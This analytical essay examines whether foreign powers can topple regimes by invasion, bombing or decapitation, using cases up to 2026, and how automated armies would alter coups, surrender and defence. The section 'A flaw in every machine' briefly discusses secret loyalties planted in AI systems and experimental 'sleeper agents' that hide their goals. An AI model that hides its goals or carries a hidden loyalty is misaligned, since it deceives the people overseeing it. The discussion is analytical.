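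Biddle's best reply is that the 8,000 to 12,000 foreigners on the Taliban's side, many of them al-Qaeda members, lost even though few of them changed sides. They sometimes threatened to kill Afghans who tried to run away. Their defeats included two battles near Kandahar in early December. But Biddle himself writes that the outcome was often in doubt against such opponents. The foreign fighters learned to spread out and hide from aircraft, and Afghan troops had to attack the survivors at close range. In mountains near the Pakistani border that December, Afghan allies failed to press their attack and many al-Qaeda fighters escaped. An army of 45,000 men with that much determination might well have stopped the Northern Alliance, even with American bombers overhead.

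The bombing campaign in 2001 still needed a capable army on the ground, and Afghans supplied nearly all of it. Their help was therefore necessary to the campaign as the United States fought it, but perhaps not to overthrowing the Taliban. *Winning With Allies* (Andres, Wills and Griffith, 2005) reports that about fifty special forces personnel accomplished what planners had thought would take 50,000 American ground troops. Without Afghan help, the United States could have sent that many, and after 11 September it probably would have. Against completely loyal defenders it might have needed a larger army, which would have taken longer to arrive.

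Andres and his co-authors think other invaders could use the Afghan method widely, while Biddle's later article, *Allies, Airpower, and Modern Warfare*, finds that it works in fewer places. On either view, the attacker needs an ally with soldiers. A dictatorship that had disarmed all its opponents would leave an invader with no equivalent of the Northern Alliance.

### Japan: a surrender before the invasion

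Japanese troops were so reluctant to give up that American commanders doubted the war would end even if the government surrendered. Frank writes in *Ending the Asia-Pacific War* that American military chiefs knew of no Japanese unit that had surrendered during the Pacific war. For Japan to surrender, he writes, someone with legitimate authority had to decide to capitulate, and then the armed forces had to obey.

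The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. On 9 August, the Soviet Union attacked Japanese forces in Manchuria and the Americans bombed Nagasaki. The six men who led Japan's government and armed forces still could not agree on terms for surrender. The foreign minister wanted to accept the Allied terms if the imperial institution survived. The army minister and the two chiefs of staff also wanted Japan to disarm its own forces, try its own war criminals and avoid occupation. That night, the prime minister asked Emperor Hirohito to break the deadlock, and he sided with the foreign minister.

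The Allies replied that the emperor would be subordinate to the commander of the occupation. Several leaders found this unacceptable, and Hirohito had to intervene again on 14 August. That night, army officers occupied the imperial palace to stop the surrender. When the commander of the palace guards refused to join them, they shot him and forged an order in his name, as Ian Toll recounts in Time. Senior officers would not support the coup, and it failed.

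Japan's forces overseas were also not certain to obey. The senior commanders in China and Southeast Asia at first announced that they would not comply, and getting them to do so took several more days. Japan's forces had been defying their own government for at least fifteen years, according to The National WWII Museum's *To Bear the Unbearable*, and Japanese leaders had feared that they would disobey even the emperor. On 2 September, Japan formally surrendered, and Hirohito and his government came under the authority of the American occupation commander.

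This decision was probably necessary to the regime's defeat. The Americans planned to land on Kyushu, the southernmost main island, on 1 November and near Tokyo the following March. Their planners had expected to meet six Japanese divisions on Kyushu at first and eight to ten eventually. By August, intercepted messages had revealed fourteen. Japan also had about 10,700 aircraft ready, many for suicide attacks, though planners had expected at most 3,000. General MacArthur was to command the invasion, and his intelligence chief warned that attacking with no advantage in numbers was "not the recipe for victory".

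American commanders disagreed about whether to go ahead. MacArthur dismissed the new reports as exaggerated. In May, Admiral Nimitz, the senior naval officer in the Pacific, had privately withdrawn his support for any invasion. President Truman was mainly worried about casualties and had approved only the Kyushu landing. Even if that landing had succeeded, four to five million Japanese would still have been under arms across Asia and the Pacific. Japan's strategy was to kill so many Americans in the first landing that the United States would negotiate. If that strategy had worked, much of the regime might have survived.

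The argument that Japan's surrender made an Allied victory easier but was not necessary for it starts with Japan's shortage of food. American submarines, aircraft and mines had cut off nearly all food imports. The Japanese government expected a rice crop of about 6.4 million tonnes, compared with 10 million in 1942. About half the population lived in areas that could not feed themselves, and a new American bombing plan gave priority to the railways that supplied those areas. According to Frank, about two days of air attacks could have cut the most important lines and put millions of people at risk of starvation.

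More atomic bombs were also on the way. The prime minister later told American interrogators that such weapons meant the United States might not need to invade, which would have denied the Japanese army the battle it was relying on. The U.S. Naval Institute (1955) traced thinking about surrender back to the first year of the war and argued that it grew stronger as defeats accumulated. On this account, Japan was going to be defeated whatever the emperor decided, and he recognised this.

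This argument's weakness is that hunger alone does not remove a government. Starving people have to revolt, or the government has to fear that they will. Frank gives considerable evidence that Japan's leaders feared a revolt. Navy Minister Yonai privately called the atomic bombs and the Soviet attack "gifts from the gods" because they allowed Japan to stop fighting without admitting how bad things were at home. When Hirohito explained his decision to surrender, he spoke repeatedly of the domestic situation and mentioned the Soviet attack only twice. He also said that he had lost faith in the army's plan to defeat an invasion.

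The blockade therefore worked partly by threatening cooperation inside Japan. If everyone in Japan had stayed loyal through a famine, the Allies would still have had to land and take Tokyo. By late 1946 they could probably have beaten Japanese troops who were hungry and short of fuel. It is much less clear that American voters and politicians would have accepted the losses more than a year after Germany's defeat, when the alternative was a compromise peace.

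Surrender is also different from desertion. The Japanese soldiers who laid down their arms in August 1945 were obeying their ruler, while the plotters who wanted to keep fighting rebelled. A perfectly loyal army, of men or machines, can stop fighting all at once if the person it obeys tells it to. Most German soldiers were still following Hitler's orders in April 1945, but he refused to surrender, so the Red Army had to fight its way through Berlin.

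## Bombing a regime or seizing its ruler without an invasion

Foreign powers have killed or captured rulers without invading, and bombing has sometimes forced governments to change policy, but no regime has clearly fallen to air attack alone. In January 2026, United States forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, and in February the United States joined Israel in strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. In December, people who had risen under Maduro and Khamenei still governed both countries.

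An invading army can put its own soldiers in ministries and police stations, but bombing or a raid leaves those buildings under the control of whoever held them before. An attacker that does not invade therefore needs somebody inside the country to act. The ruler can give in, his colleagues can remove him, his soldiers can stop obeying, or rebels can march on the capital.

*Operations Against Enemy Leaders* (Hosmer 2001) reviews about 24 cases since the Second World War in which the United States or another power attacked enemy leaders or planned to. Only invasion worked consistently. Otherwise, American help worked when the army had already largely stopped cooperating with the ruler. US-backed coups succeeded in Iran in 1953 and South Vietnam in 1963, where the governments had little support from their own armies. In Guatemala in 1954, limited air attacks and a show of force on the ground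 were enough because the army would not defend the president. In Libya, Panama and Iraq, where rulers had loyal guards and informers everywhere, the plots either collapsed early or were defeated.

### Pape's claim

Robert Pape, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, has studied air campaigns for three decades. In *The Air Power Illusion*, an essay from the early days of the Iran war, he writes that no regime in modern history has fallen solely because of bombing. He told CBS News that governments had tried to topple regimes with air power alone for more than a century and had never succeeded (*Airstrikes alone unlikely to result in regime change in Iran, expert warns*).

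Pape argues that regimes fall when the people at the centre become more afraid of staying than of leaving. Fear makes them hesitate over orders, some then defect, and eventually the ruler has nobody left to enforce his decisions. For this to happen, insiders must believe both that the ruler cannot protect them and that somebody else can. Pape takes the second condition from Thomas Schelling, who argued that a threat works only if it comes with an assurance that people who comply will be safe.

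Bombing can show insiders that their ruler cannot protect them, but it does not give them a safe way to defect. If a general offers the attacker his country's oil or nuclear material, his own guards may shoot him, and a foreign air force can do little to stop them. If the regime falls, he may still face exile, prison or execution. A foreign attack also lets the regime present its own survival as the nation's, and gives the security services a reason to crack down.

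Pape's best example is the 1991 Gulf War. American planners hoped to paralyse Saddam Hussein's government, and aircraft struck nearly 250 government targets, including command bunkers and intelligence buildings. The Republican Guard held together and no senior group defected. Rebels rose in much of the country that March, but only after the Iraqi army had lost a ground war. The Guard crushed them.

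His example of the July 1944 plot against Hitler is less convincing. He thinks the plot failed partly because fear of foreign occupation outweighed officers' discontent. But the news that Hitler had survived also deterred many officers in Berlin, who might have behaved differently if the bomb had killed him.

Pape thinks air power can be useful. His 1996 book *Bombing to Win* covers more than thirty campaigns and, according to Just Security's *Strategic Attack on Iran*, compares four ways of coercing an enemy from the air: punishing the population, threatening worse damage to come, attacking the leadership, and making the enemy's military plans unworkable. The last, which he calls denial, has by far the best record. Aircraft working with a ground army have repeatedly destroyed enemy forces in the field.

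### Yugoslavia in 1999 and Libya in 2011

NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999 to make President Slobodan Milošević withdraw his forces from Kosovo, where they were driving out the Albanian population. He withdrew them in June but stayed in power. *Regime Change from the Sky* (Smith, 2026) notes that nobody can say with confidence what changed his mind. Damage to the economy, political pressure at home and the prospect of a ground invasion may all have contributed.

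Milošević fell sixteen months after the bombing stopped. He lost a presidential election in September 2000 and tried to avoid conceding. On 5 October huge crowds gathered in Belgrade, most of the police and army declined to use force, and he gave up power within days. The war had probably weakened him, and Smith thinks it helped bring him down, but it was voters, protesters and disobedient police who removed him. The case therefore fits Pape's claim, and it shows how a bombing campaign can contribute to a defection long after it ends.

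An uprising began in Libya in February 2011. Muammar Gaddafi's interior minister, Abdel Fattah Younis, defected within days and later commanded rebel forces. The first Western strikes came on 19 March, as government troops were closing in on the rebels' main city, Benghazi. Rebels took Tripoli in August and killed Gaddafi in October.

Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, argues that Libya is evidence against regime change from the air, because organised rebels did the fighting on the ground. She is right about the ground fighting, but the rebels would probably have lost Benghazi without air support, so they did not overthrow Gaddafi by themselves either.

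The order of events in Libya also helps to test Pape's mechanism. The first important defections came before the bombing, so fear of bombs cannot explain them. Other officials defected after it began, including the foreign minister, Moussa Koussa, who flew to Britain on 30 March. By then the rebels had a government with foreign backing, and a defector could hope for protection. Bombing probably encourages defection when insiders have another side to join.

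### Venezuela: a new president from the old government

American forces seized Maduro in Caracas on 3 January 2026 and took him and his wife, Cilia Flores, to New York, where he faces drug-trafficking charges. The vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president. Farley writes in *The Problem with the Iran War of 2026* that the operation left the rest of the regime in place. President Trump has often cited it as a model because the new leader cooperates with Washington.

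The raid succeeded without the defections that Pape describes because the United States offered to let the remaining insiders keep their positions if they changed the regime's policies. Pape's two conditions help explain why they might have accepted. The capture showed that Venezuela's armed forces could not protect a president, and officials who cooperated with the United States could expect it to leave them alone.

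The arrangement has lasted, and Rodríguez has stayed on past her 180-day interim mandate. It was due to expire on 3 July, nine days after two earthquakes killed more than 2,500 people, and nobody knew what would follow, according to MercoPress' *Six months after Maduro's capture, Rodríguez's interim mandate expires after the quake* (2026). In September, *Crecen las presiones por elecciones presidenciales tras ocho meses de gobierno tutelado* (Espinoza, 2026) described the country as having spent eight months under a supervised government. A Venezuelan group was demanding a timetable for a presidential election, and faced obstacles from Trump as well as Rodríguez.

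On 29 October Rodríguez promised elections under a new electoral authority but set no date, according to MercoPress' *I am the right person* (2026). She presented herself as the right leader to manage the change, saying that only someone who knew the Venezuelan state from the inside could do it. Xinhua's *Venezuela's acting president says "revamped" electoral body to organize future elections* (2026) reported that she also ordered a review of state-owned assets that the government might privatise or return to their former owners. In November she told The New Yorker that she had never wished to take part in elections, but answered "I don't know" when asked whether she would run, according to Mann's *Venezuela's Leader Leaves Her Candidacy Open* (2026).

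Venezuela has a new ruler, and its policy has moved towards what Washington wanted. It is harder to say whether the regime has changed. Rodríguez comes from Maduro's circle and has not won a presidential election, which suggests that the rules about who can rule are much the same. But a regime also includes the rules about who has a say in policy, and the US government now has a large say. An election that the opposition could win would show that the regime had changed, but without one, Venezuela looks like the old regime under foreign supervision.

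### Iran: a new leader and a worse war

The attack on Iran was much larger. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and the opening strikes killed Khamenei and dozens of senior officials. Trump called on Iranians to take over their government and told the security forces to lay down their arms or die.

The regime had used live ammunition to put down the mass protests of January, only weeks before the attack, so everyone knew that its forces were willing to shoot. Smith argued in April that Iran had dissent but no organised opposition that could seize power and hold it. There were also no foreign ground troops to take advantage of the confusion.

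Iran had also prepared to lose its leaders. Its Mosaic Defense plan had spread authority among many commanders so that others could take over if a strike destroyed a headquarters. The Revolutionary Guards kept firing missiles while Mojtaba Khamenei took over from his father. By July, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran's New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (2026), a group of military, clerical and civilian figures was making the decisions. Trump said the war had removed a first and a second "set" of leaders, and called the third "smart" and "very rational".

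The war moved Iran's policy further from what the attackers wanted. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a fifth of the world's oil and was open when the war began. Two rounds of diplomacy had brought only temporary pauses in the fighting by August, according to Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026). Just Security argues that killing Khamenei on the first night used up the attackers' greatest threat before any bargaining began, and convinced the regime that its survival was at stake. A government has little reason to make concessions if it expects to be destroyed whatever it does.

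At the end of November, Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's national security council, appeared on CNN in his Revolutionary Guards uniform. According to Azizi, he said the Strait of Hormuz would stay closed until the United States accepted seven conditions, among them the release of frozen Iranian money and an end to the American blockade of Iran's ports. He had still not backed down on 4 December, when Israel National News' *Iran challenges Trump over Hormuz, refuses to back down on seven demands* (2026) quoted him accusing Trump of being unable to admit defeat.

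The war badly damaged Iran's armed forces, and Mina (2026) points out in *Survival Is Not Strength* that a regime can survive a war without coming out of it strong. Milošević looked secure for more than a year after he gave up Kosovo, but then he lost power. If Iran's government falls in 2027, historians will reasonably ask how much the bombing contributed. As of December 2026, the bombing has changed Iran's ruler, but the regime is still in power.

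| Case | Change of ruler | Change of policy | Change of regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yugoslavia, 1999 | Not until 2000 | Yes, withdrew from Kosovo | Not until 2000, after an election and protests |
| Libya, 2011 | Yes | Overtaken by the regime's fall | Yes, with rebels on the ground |
| Venezuela, 2026 | Yes | Yes, towards US demands | Not clearly, by December |
| Iran, 2026 | Yes | Mostly away from US demands | No, by December |

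Both attacks of 2026 would probably count as foreign-imposed regime change under Downes's definition, although neither had clearly ended a regime by December.

### Whether "never" is too strong

Smith calls it a cliché that air power cannot change a regime, and objects that people who repeat it seldom define their terms. Air power can mean bombing alone or a whole system of surveillance and strikes. Regime change can mean destroying a ruling order, removing its leaders, or installing a more compliant government. If a more compliant government is enough, regime change is much easier to achieve, and Venezuela counts as an example, although soldiers on the ground had to seize Maduro.

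Smith mostly agrees with Pape, and finds that other pressures mattered in Japan in 1945, Yugoslavia and Libya. He disagrees about how certain the conclusion is. He thinks air attack could help bring down a regime under the right conditions, but that the attacker usually does not control those conditions and observers often recognise a tipping point only afterwards.

The word "solely" also makes Pape's claim very hard to disprove. Countries at war nearly always face blockades, sanctions, rebels or enemy troops as well as bombs, so a defender of the claim can point to another cause. Pape sometimes makes a weaker claim that is easier to defend. In *The Illusion of Control*, he writes that air power "rarely dismantles regimes" and more often strengthens them.

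A record of no successes is also less conclusive than it sounds. Suppose that bombing had a 10% chance of toppling a regime each time somebody tried it. Thirty attempts in a row would still fail about 4% of the time:

0.9^30 ≈ 0.04

Most of the campaigns that Pape has studied had more limited aims than bringing down a government, so there were fewer real attempts. If there were ten, and each had the same 10% chance of success, all ten would fail about a third of the time. The record rules out the idea that bombing reliably brings down governments, but it cannot show that the chance is zero. Any stronger conclusion depends largely on Pape's explanation of why bombing fails.

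Part of the historical evidence is also out of date. When Hosmer wrote in 2001, every American attempt to kill a senior enemy leader by direct attack had failed, except the 1943 shootdown of Japanese admiral Isoroku Yamamoto's aircraft. Hosmer lists Fidel Castro, Gaddafi, Saddam Hussein, Osama bin Laden and Milošević among those who escaped. They had elaborate security, hid in bunkers or among civilians, and were protected by legal limits on how the United States could attack them. But in 2026 the United States captured one head of state and helped to kill another within two months.

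Rulers have clearly become easier to kill or capture, but there is much less evidence that doing so has become more useful, since competent deputies took over in both countries. Smith expects unmanned aircraft and AI to let attackers keep up the pressure at less risk to themselves, but not to make that pressure any more likely to bring political change.

### An automated regime would have few people to frighten

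All of this evidence comes from regimes run by people. Nobody has bombed an automated regime, so any conclusion about one is conjecture, even if the mechanism fits earlier cases well.

If Pape is right about how regimes fall, automation would remove most of the people his mechanism depends on. Machines that patrolled the streets and guarded the ministries would not worry about what the next government might do to them. The police in Belgrade could decide in October 2000 that Milošević was finished, whereas automated police would have cleared the streets on his orders. If Libya's forces had been automated, an interior minister who defected would have taken no troops with him.

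Bombing might also become a less effective way to change a ruler's policy. Hosmer suggests that some rulers accept an attacker's terms because they fear more bombing will set off a revolt, a danger they may exaggerate. Japan's leaders feared unrest in 1945, and Milošević may have feared it in 1999. A ruler whose machines could control any crowd would not need to concede for that reason, though he might still do so to save his life, his factories or the machines themselves.

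On the other hand, an automated police force might be easier to bomb than a human one. Farley points out that Iran has more police stations than the United States has Tomahawk cruise missiles, and human police can also work out of a school or a garage. Machines need electricity, communications and repairs, and many might depend on a few large data centres. An attacker that destroyed those could disable the police without persuading anybody to defect. A careful regime would spread its computers out and build machines that could work without them, and nobody knows how well such attacks or defences would work.

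Each of the few remaining human insiders would matter more than any general does now. One colonel's defection makes little difference to an army of 100,000, but if five people shared control of all the machines, one of them might be able to lock out the others or let the attacker in.

### Killing the people who command the machines

According to US Air Force doctrine, as quoted by Just Security, attacks on leaders work best against "a single charismatic and authoritarian figure who cannot be easily replaced", or against rigid hierarchies. Where institutions share authority, another official takes over. Iran is good evidence of this, and Venezuela fits too. An automated regime could be an extreme example of dependence on a single leader. If its machines obeyed only one man, his death might leave nobody with the authority to give them orders.

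He could share that authority to guard against this, but sharing it has a price. Suppose that *n* people hold authority over the machines and that any *k* of them, acting together, can give a valid order. It takes *k* defectors to hand over the machines. To leave too few people to command them, an attacker must kill *n* − *k* + 1. The two numbers always have the same sum:

*k* + (*n* − *k* + 1) = *n* + 1

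If any one of five people can give orders, an attacker has to kill all five, but a single defector can hand over everything. If all five must agree, a traitor needs four accomplices, but one death is enough to paralyse the regime. If three of the five must agree, three defectors can hand over control and three deaths can paralyse the regime. Without enlarging the group, the ruler can protect himself better against treachery only by making decapitation easier. To protect himself better against both, he has to admit more people, which brings back some of the insiders that automation had allowed him to do without.

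A ruling group would be more likely to survive bombing if its remaining members could quickly replace the dead, because the attacker would then have to kill enough of them at almost the same time. The opening strikes on Iran, which killed dozens of senior officials, suggest that a capable air force can sometimes do this.

A ruler could also arrange the succession in advance. Dictators are often reluctant to name an heir, because the heir then has a reason to want them dead. Software might avoid this problem by keeping the name secret, even from the heir, until the ruler died. The ruler would then have to trust whoever wrote the software, and be sure that nobody could make the machines register him as dead while he was alive.

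If no successor had been arranged, the result would depend on what the designers had told the machines to do. They might shut down, and a crowd could then walk into the ministries and end the regime without an invasion. They might obey anyone who obtained the right passwords. Or they might keep following their last orders, as Davidson and colleagues suggest AI systems could after a dictator's death, and arrest people even though no one was left in the government.

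An attacker ought to worry about killing everyone whose orders the regime's machines accept. Just Security notes that the United States has often avoided attacking enemy leaders so that somebody would be left to make peace. Hosmer makes a similar point about a wartime proposal to bomb the imperial palace in Tokyo, which might have made Japan surrender much later if it had killed Emperor Hirohito. Other Japanese leaders could at least have tried to order a surrender in his place, but nobody could do so if the machines accepted orders only from people who were dead.

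The attacker would also have to find the people in charge. Leaders have often escaped because attackers did not know where they were, and a ruler served mainly by machines would have fewer cooks, drivers and bodyguards who might talk. Mojtaba Khamenei has shown that a leader can be obeyed without appearing in public. By June, according to Space War's *Is Iran's new supreme leader taking up the reins of power?*, he had issued about a dozen written statements and no images of him had emerged, which left outsiders unsure how much power he had. His subordinates have to decide whether to trust such messages, whereas machines could instantly check a digital signature. Hackers might still try to steal the signing key or trace the signal to the ruler's hiding place.

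An attacker might do better to copy the Venezuelan operation and leave alive a successor willing to make a deal. In Caracas, Rodríguez had to keep the army and the ruling party on her side while she cooperated with the country that had seized her president. The heir to an automated regime would not have this difficulty, because the machines would obey him whatever he agreed to. The foreign power could get the policies it wanted while the population remained under the control of the same machines.

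## How automating soldiers and police changes a regime's defence against invasion

A regime that replaced its soldiers with loyal machines would probably be harder to invade as well as to overthrow from within. Dictators often weaken their own armies for fear of coups, and a ruler whose army could not rebel would have no reason to do so. His troops would not run away either. The main danger would be a flaw that all the machines shared, because an invader who found it might disable the whole army at once.

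### The guardianship dilemma

An army strong enough to keep out invaders is usually strong enough to remove the ruler. Machiavelli noticed this about mercenary captains, since a good one may turn on his employer and a bad one loses the war. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. In its simple version, a ruler with a dangerous neighbour has to build up his army, which makes a coup more likely.

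In *The Guardianship Dilemma*, McMahon and Slantchev (2015) modelled this reasoning mathematically and concluded that the simple version is wrong. In the model, a ruler appoints a general and decides how many troops and weapons to give him. The general either stays loyal or attempts a coup. Whoever is in power afterwards has to defeat an outside threat, which could be a foreign army or a rebellion.

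The chance of winning each fight depends on the relative strength of the two sides. Call the army's strength *S* and the outside threat's strength *T*, and let the guards who protect the ruler have a strength of 1. A coup then succeeds with probability *S*/(*S* + 1), and the army defeats the outside threat with probability *S*/(*S* + *T*). The general's payoff is 1 if he ends up ruling, *b* if he stays loyal and the regime survives, and 0 if he is defeated. A coup also costs him *c*, whether or not it works. He stays loyal if

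*b* × *S*/(*S* + *T*) ≥ *S*/(*S* + 1) × *S*/(*S* + *T*) − *c*

The paper's charts use *b* = 0.25 and *c* = 0.30. With those values, if the army's strength is 3 and the threat's is 1, loyalty is worth about 0.19 to the general and a coup about 0.26, so he rebels. If the threat's strength is 4, loyalty is worth 0.11 and a coup only 0.02, so he stays loyal. After a coup, he would have to face the same enemy himself and would probably lose.

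Serious threats therefore make the army more loyal, which McMahon and Slantchev call "circling the wagons". *When War Helps Civil–military Relations* (Talmadge and Piplani, 2016) provides some statistical support for this, finding that the risk of a coup declines during long wars between states.

In the model, a ruler who knows how large the threat is can always prevent a coup. Given the paper's figures for the general's competence and the cost of weapons, a ruler facing a threat of 4 would want an army of strength 4 and can safely have one, which gives him a 50% chance of surviving. A ruler facing a threat of 1 would want an army of strength 3, but the general would rebel if its strength exceeded about 2.2. The ruler therefore keeps the army at that limit, which lowers his chance of surviving from 75% to 69%.

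A ruler faces a serious dilemma when his general knows more about the enemy than he does. If the ruler thinks the threat is probably small, he will keep his army's strength at 2.2, and if the threat turns out to be 4, his chance of surviving is only 35%. If he builds a much stronger army because he expects a large threat, the general will attempt a coup on learning that the threat is small. McMahon and Slantchev therefore attribute the dilemma to uncertainty about the enemy's strength rather than to that strength alone.

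In the model, the general cannot make a deal with the invader, which is an important gap for studying invasions. He has to fight the outside threat whether he rebels or not. Real commanders sometimes change sides, as many did in Afghanistan in 2001, and a powerful invader gives them more reason to. Paine argues in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that during uprisings and rebellions, an army can betray a ruler by declining to fight for him, and that competent armies have less reason to save the old regime because they often survive a change of regime. An invader who promised to keep the officers in their jobs could exploit the same motive.

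### How fear of coups damages armies

Rulers who fear their generals change how the army is run as well as limiting its budget. *The Dictator's Army* (Talmadge 2015) examines how dictatorships promote officers, train troops, organise command and handle information. A regime preparing for a conventional war promotes competent officers, holds realistic exercises, lets field commanders make decisions and encourages units to share information. A regime preparing to stop a coup tends to do the opposite, because officers who can coordinate several units against a foreign army can also coordinate them against the ruler.

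Talmadge compares North Vietnam with South Vietnam, and Iran with Iraq during their war of 1980 to 1988. The two Vietnams had similar population sizes, levels of economic development and colonial histories, and the South received enormous American aid. But the South's leaders mostly organised their army to prevent coups, and it fought worse than the North's.

Comparing North and South Vietnam can miss other differences between them, so the most useful evidence comes from inside South Vietnam. *Explaining Military Effectiveness* (2011), the dissertation behind Talmadge's book, reports that South Vietnam's leaders placed fewer of their usual restrictions on the army's 1st Division. In the war's major battles, the division fought about as well as North Vietnamese units. The leaders may have given it more freedom because it was already good, but its record makes it hard to blame the South's performance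 entirely on national culture or the enemy's ideology.

The effectiveness of Iraq's army changed under Saddam Hussein. Iran had three times as many people and Iraq had better weapons, but for the first six years of their war neither side could make much use of its advantages. Saddam then became more worried about losing the war and relaxed his controls on the army, which improved. By 1991 it was ineffective again. Talmadge (2013), in *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance*, attributes this to another change in what Saddam feared.

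McMahon and Slantchev dispute part of this account. They argue that a ruler should always want a competent general, because the ruler can keep him loyal by giving him fewer troops, whereas an incompetent general wastes whatever troops he gets. They found that 19 of 27 members of Iraq's high command from 1987 and 1988 kept their posts or were promoted after the war with Iran. If Saddam had wanted incompetent generals in peacetime, he should have removed more of the 27.

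This is decent evidence that he valued competence at the top, at least until about 1990. It does not contradict most of Talmadge's account, since a capable general can still command badly trained troops who are forbidden to talk to neighbouring units. On either view, fear of a coup reduced Iraq's fighting power by making its forces smaller or worse.

Narang and Talmadge (2018), in *Civil-military Pathologies and Defeat in War*, tested the idea on many more countries. Earlier researchers had often measured relations between rulers and armies by counting recent coups, which can be misleading. When the United States and Iraq fought in 1991, neither had had a recent coup, but Iraq had avoided one by purging its officers. Narang and Talmadge instead answered thirteen questions about each country that fought a war between states over roughly a century, such as whether it had an intelligence service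 to watch the army. They then used regression, a statistical method for separating the effects of several factors, to see which answers were associated with victory or defeat.

Regimes that practised coup-proofing were substantially less likely to win, even after the analysis accounted for material strength and type of government. The same was true of countries whose armies had a large role at home. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Healthy Civilian-Military Affairs*, armies that excluded officers for reasons other than merit were about three times as likely to lose. Political indoctrination and paramilitary forces made no significant difference.

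The study cannot show that coup-proofing caused all those defeats. A shaky government is more likely to fear its officers, and it may also lose wars for other reasons, such as corruption or an unwilling population. But the result agrees with the case studies, where the mechanism is easier to see. In *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99*, Pilster and Böhmelt (2011) describe this mechanism as damage to leadership, initiative and coordination between units. They argue that the important factor is how much more of this damage an army suffers than its opponent.

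### Machines with no reason to rebel

If an army of machines reliably obeyed the ruler, he could stop protecting himself against it. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, the limit of 2.2 on the army's strength would disappear. He could build an army for the worst threat he could imagine, and if he overestimated the danger, he would lose only money. Machines without ambitions would also have no motive to mislead him about the enemy, so he would be less likely to misjudge the threat.

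A dictator who already trusts his army because a powerful enemy threatens them both would gain little from the extra loyalty of automated forces. North Vietnam's leaders, for instance, built an effective army without it. A dictator like Saddam Hussein, who had a large army but was afraid to let it fight properly, would gain the most.

A ruler whose automated forces would not turn on him could hold large exercises near the capital without fearing a coup. He could use the most capable software available to command his forces, since it would not become a rival, and let units share everything they observed. Troops that once protected him from other troops could move to the front. However, machines built for policing might be of little use against tanks, and he would need some of them to control the population during the invasion.

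Giving machines freedom to act is more difficult. A ruler who feared tampering could require them to get his approval for any important action. In battle, units would then wait for messages that might arrive late or never. This would bring back the overcentralised command that Talmadge found in coup-proofed armies, for a different reason.

Loyal machines would also deprive the invader of the sudden army collapses that helped Tanzania in Uganda and the United States in Iraq. *Until the Bitter End?* (Lehmann and Zhukov 2017) explains why such collapses spread. An army can win only if its soldiers fight together, and each soldier's decision to stay depends on whether he expects the others to stay. When one unit surrenders, soldiers elsewhere have more reason to expect their own comrades to give up, so surrender spreads from one battle to the next.

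Machines that kept fighting regardless of what those around them did would prevent desertion from spreading through an army. If an invader destroyed half of them, the other half would still fight. Leaflets and offers of amnesty would have no effect. An invader could still win without destroying every machine if it cut off their electricity, chips or spare parts, but it could no longer count on the defenders going home.

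Rulers have relied on other people to decide when a war was lost. A ruler with an automated army could keep fighting long after a human army would have given up, and nobody below him could arrange a local truce or abandon a town to save it. Only he could order a surrender, so the invader would have to persuade or frighten him, and he might be the person with the most to lose from surrendering.

An army that fights well can still lose. Talmadge points out that Germany fought well in both world wars and lost them, while the Soviet Union fought badly against Finland in 1939–40 and won. A small automated dictatorship might be unable to hold off a great power, but defeating it would take more lives and money than defeating a coup-proofed army of the same size. Some governments that would accept the losses of a war like the 2003 invasion of Iraq would not accept these greater losses.

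### A flaw in every machine

An army of humans is hard to corrupt all at once because soldiers differ, and an enemy who bribes one colonel still has to deal with the others. Machines running the same software may all have the same weakness, and Davidson and colleagues warn that an entire AI workforce could be derived from a few compromised systems. They list foreign adversaries, as well as insiders, among those who might plant a secret loyalty. Researchers have already built experimental "sleeper agents", AI systems that hide their real goals until they have a chance to act on them.

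A secret loyalty could pass from one generation of systems to the next if the regime used its existing AI to design the replacements. Tests might miss it, particularly if the regime's inspectors understood the systems less well than their developers did. A dictator who bought his army's software abroad would clearly run this risk, but developing it at home would protect him only if no foreign intelligence service had compromised his developers.

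An automated army could collapse faster than any human one. Surrender spreads among soldiers through news and rumours, which gives commanders some time to respond. If a shared flaw let an enemy stop every machine at once, commanders would have no time to respond, and perhaps nobody would be left who knew how to fight. The invader would not have to persuade any soldiers, so the attack could work even if nobody inside the regime wanted to help.

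A cautious ruler could use several systems built by separate teams. Suppose, with invented figures, that an enemy has a 20% chance of disabling any one system. If the whole army uses one system, the ruler has a 20% chance of losing everything. With four systems whose flaws are unrelated, the chance of losing all of them is far smaller:

0.2^4 = 0.0016, or about 0.2%

But the chance of losing at least one rises to 59%:

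1 − 0.8^4 ≈ 0.59

Losing a quarter of an army is usually much better than losing all of it, so the ruler should prefer four systems. But they would have to be truly separate, because systems that used the same chips or learned from the same underlying AI model might share unnoticed flaws.

Separation also has military drawbacks. Four systems that cannot exchange software or rely on each other's messages will fight together less effectively, much as Saddam's rival forces did. Each system also needs its own team of builders, any of whom might betray the ruler. The builders would be in the same position as the general in the guardianship dilemma. An invasion might keep them loyal for the reason McMahon and Slantchev give, unless the invader offered them a deal.

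### Tehran's cameras

A foreign state can turn a regime's equipment against it, as Israel did to Iran in 2026. The Iranian government had spent years building a network of street cameras to control dissent, and Israel used them to help track down Ali Khamenei for the airstrike that killed him in February. *Iran Build a Vast Camera Network to Control Dissent* (Associated Press, 2026) draws on interviews, leaked data and public statements for its account, and found that Iran had received repeated warnings that outsiders had broken into its surveillance systems.

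The evidence that the cameras helped is fairly good, though it comes largely from unnamed sources. According to Scientific American's *The hacked cameras behind the wave of assassinations in Iran*, the Associated Press relied on an intelligence official and a person briefed on the operation. In the Financial Times's *Inside the Plan to Kill Ali Khamenei*, Srivastava (2026) cited two people who said Israel had had access to nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras for years. The Associated Press and the Financial Times may have spoken to some of the same people.

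Israeli officials later told reporters that Israel had also penetrated payment platforms and the internet choke points Iran had installed to cut off its citizens' access, and that a classified AI system searched the data for clues to leaders' movements (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Officials have an interest in making such operations sound impressive and in making Iran distrust its own equipment. They also said Israel had recruited spies inside the regime, so outsiders cannot tell how much the cameras contributed.

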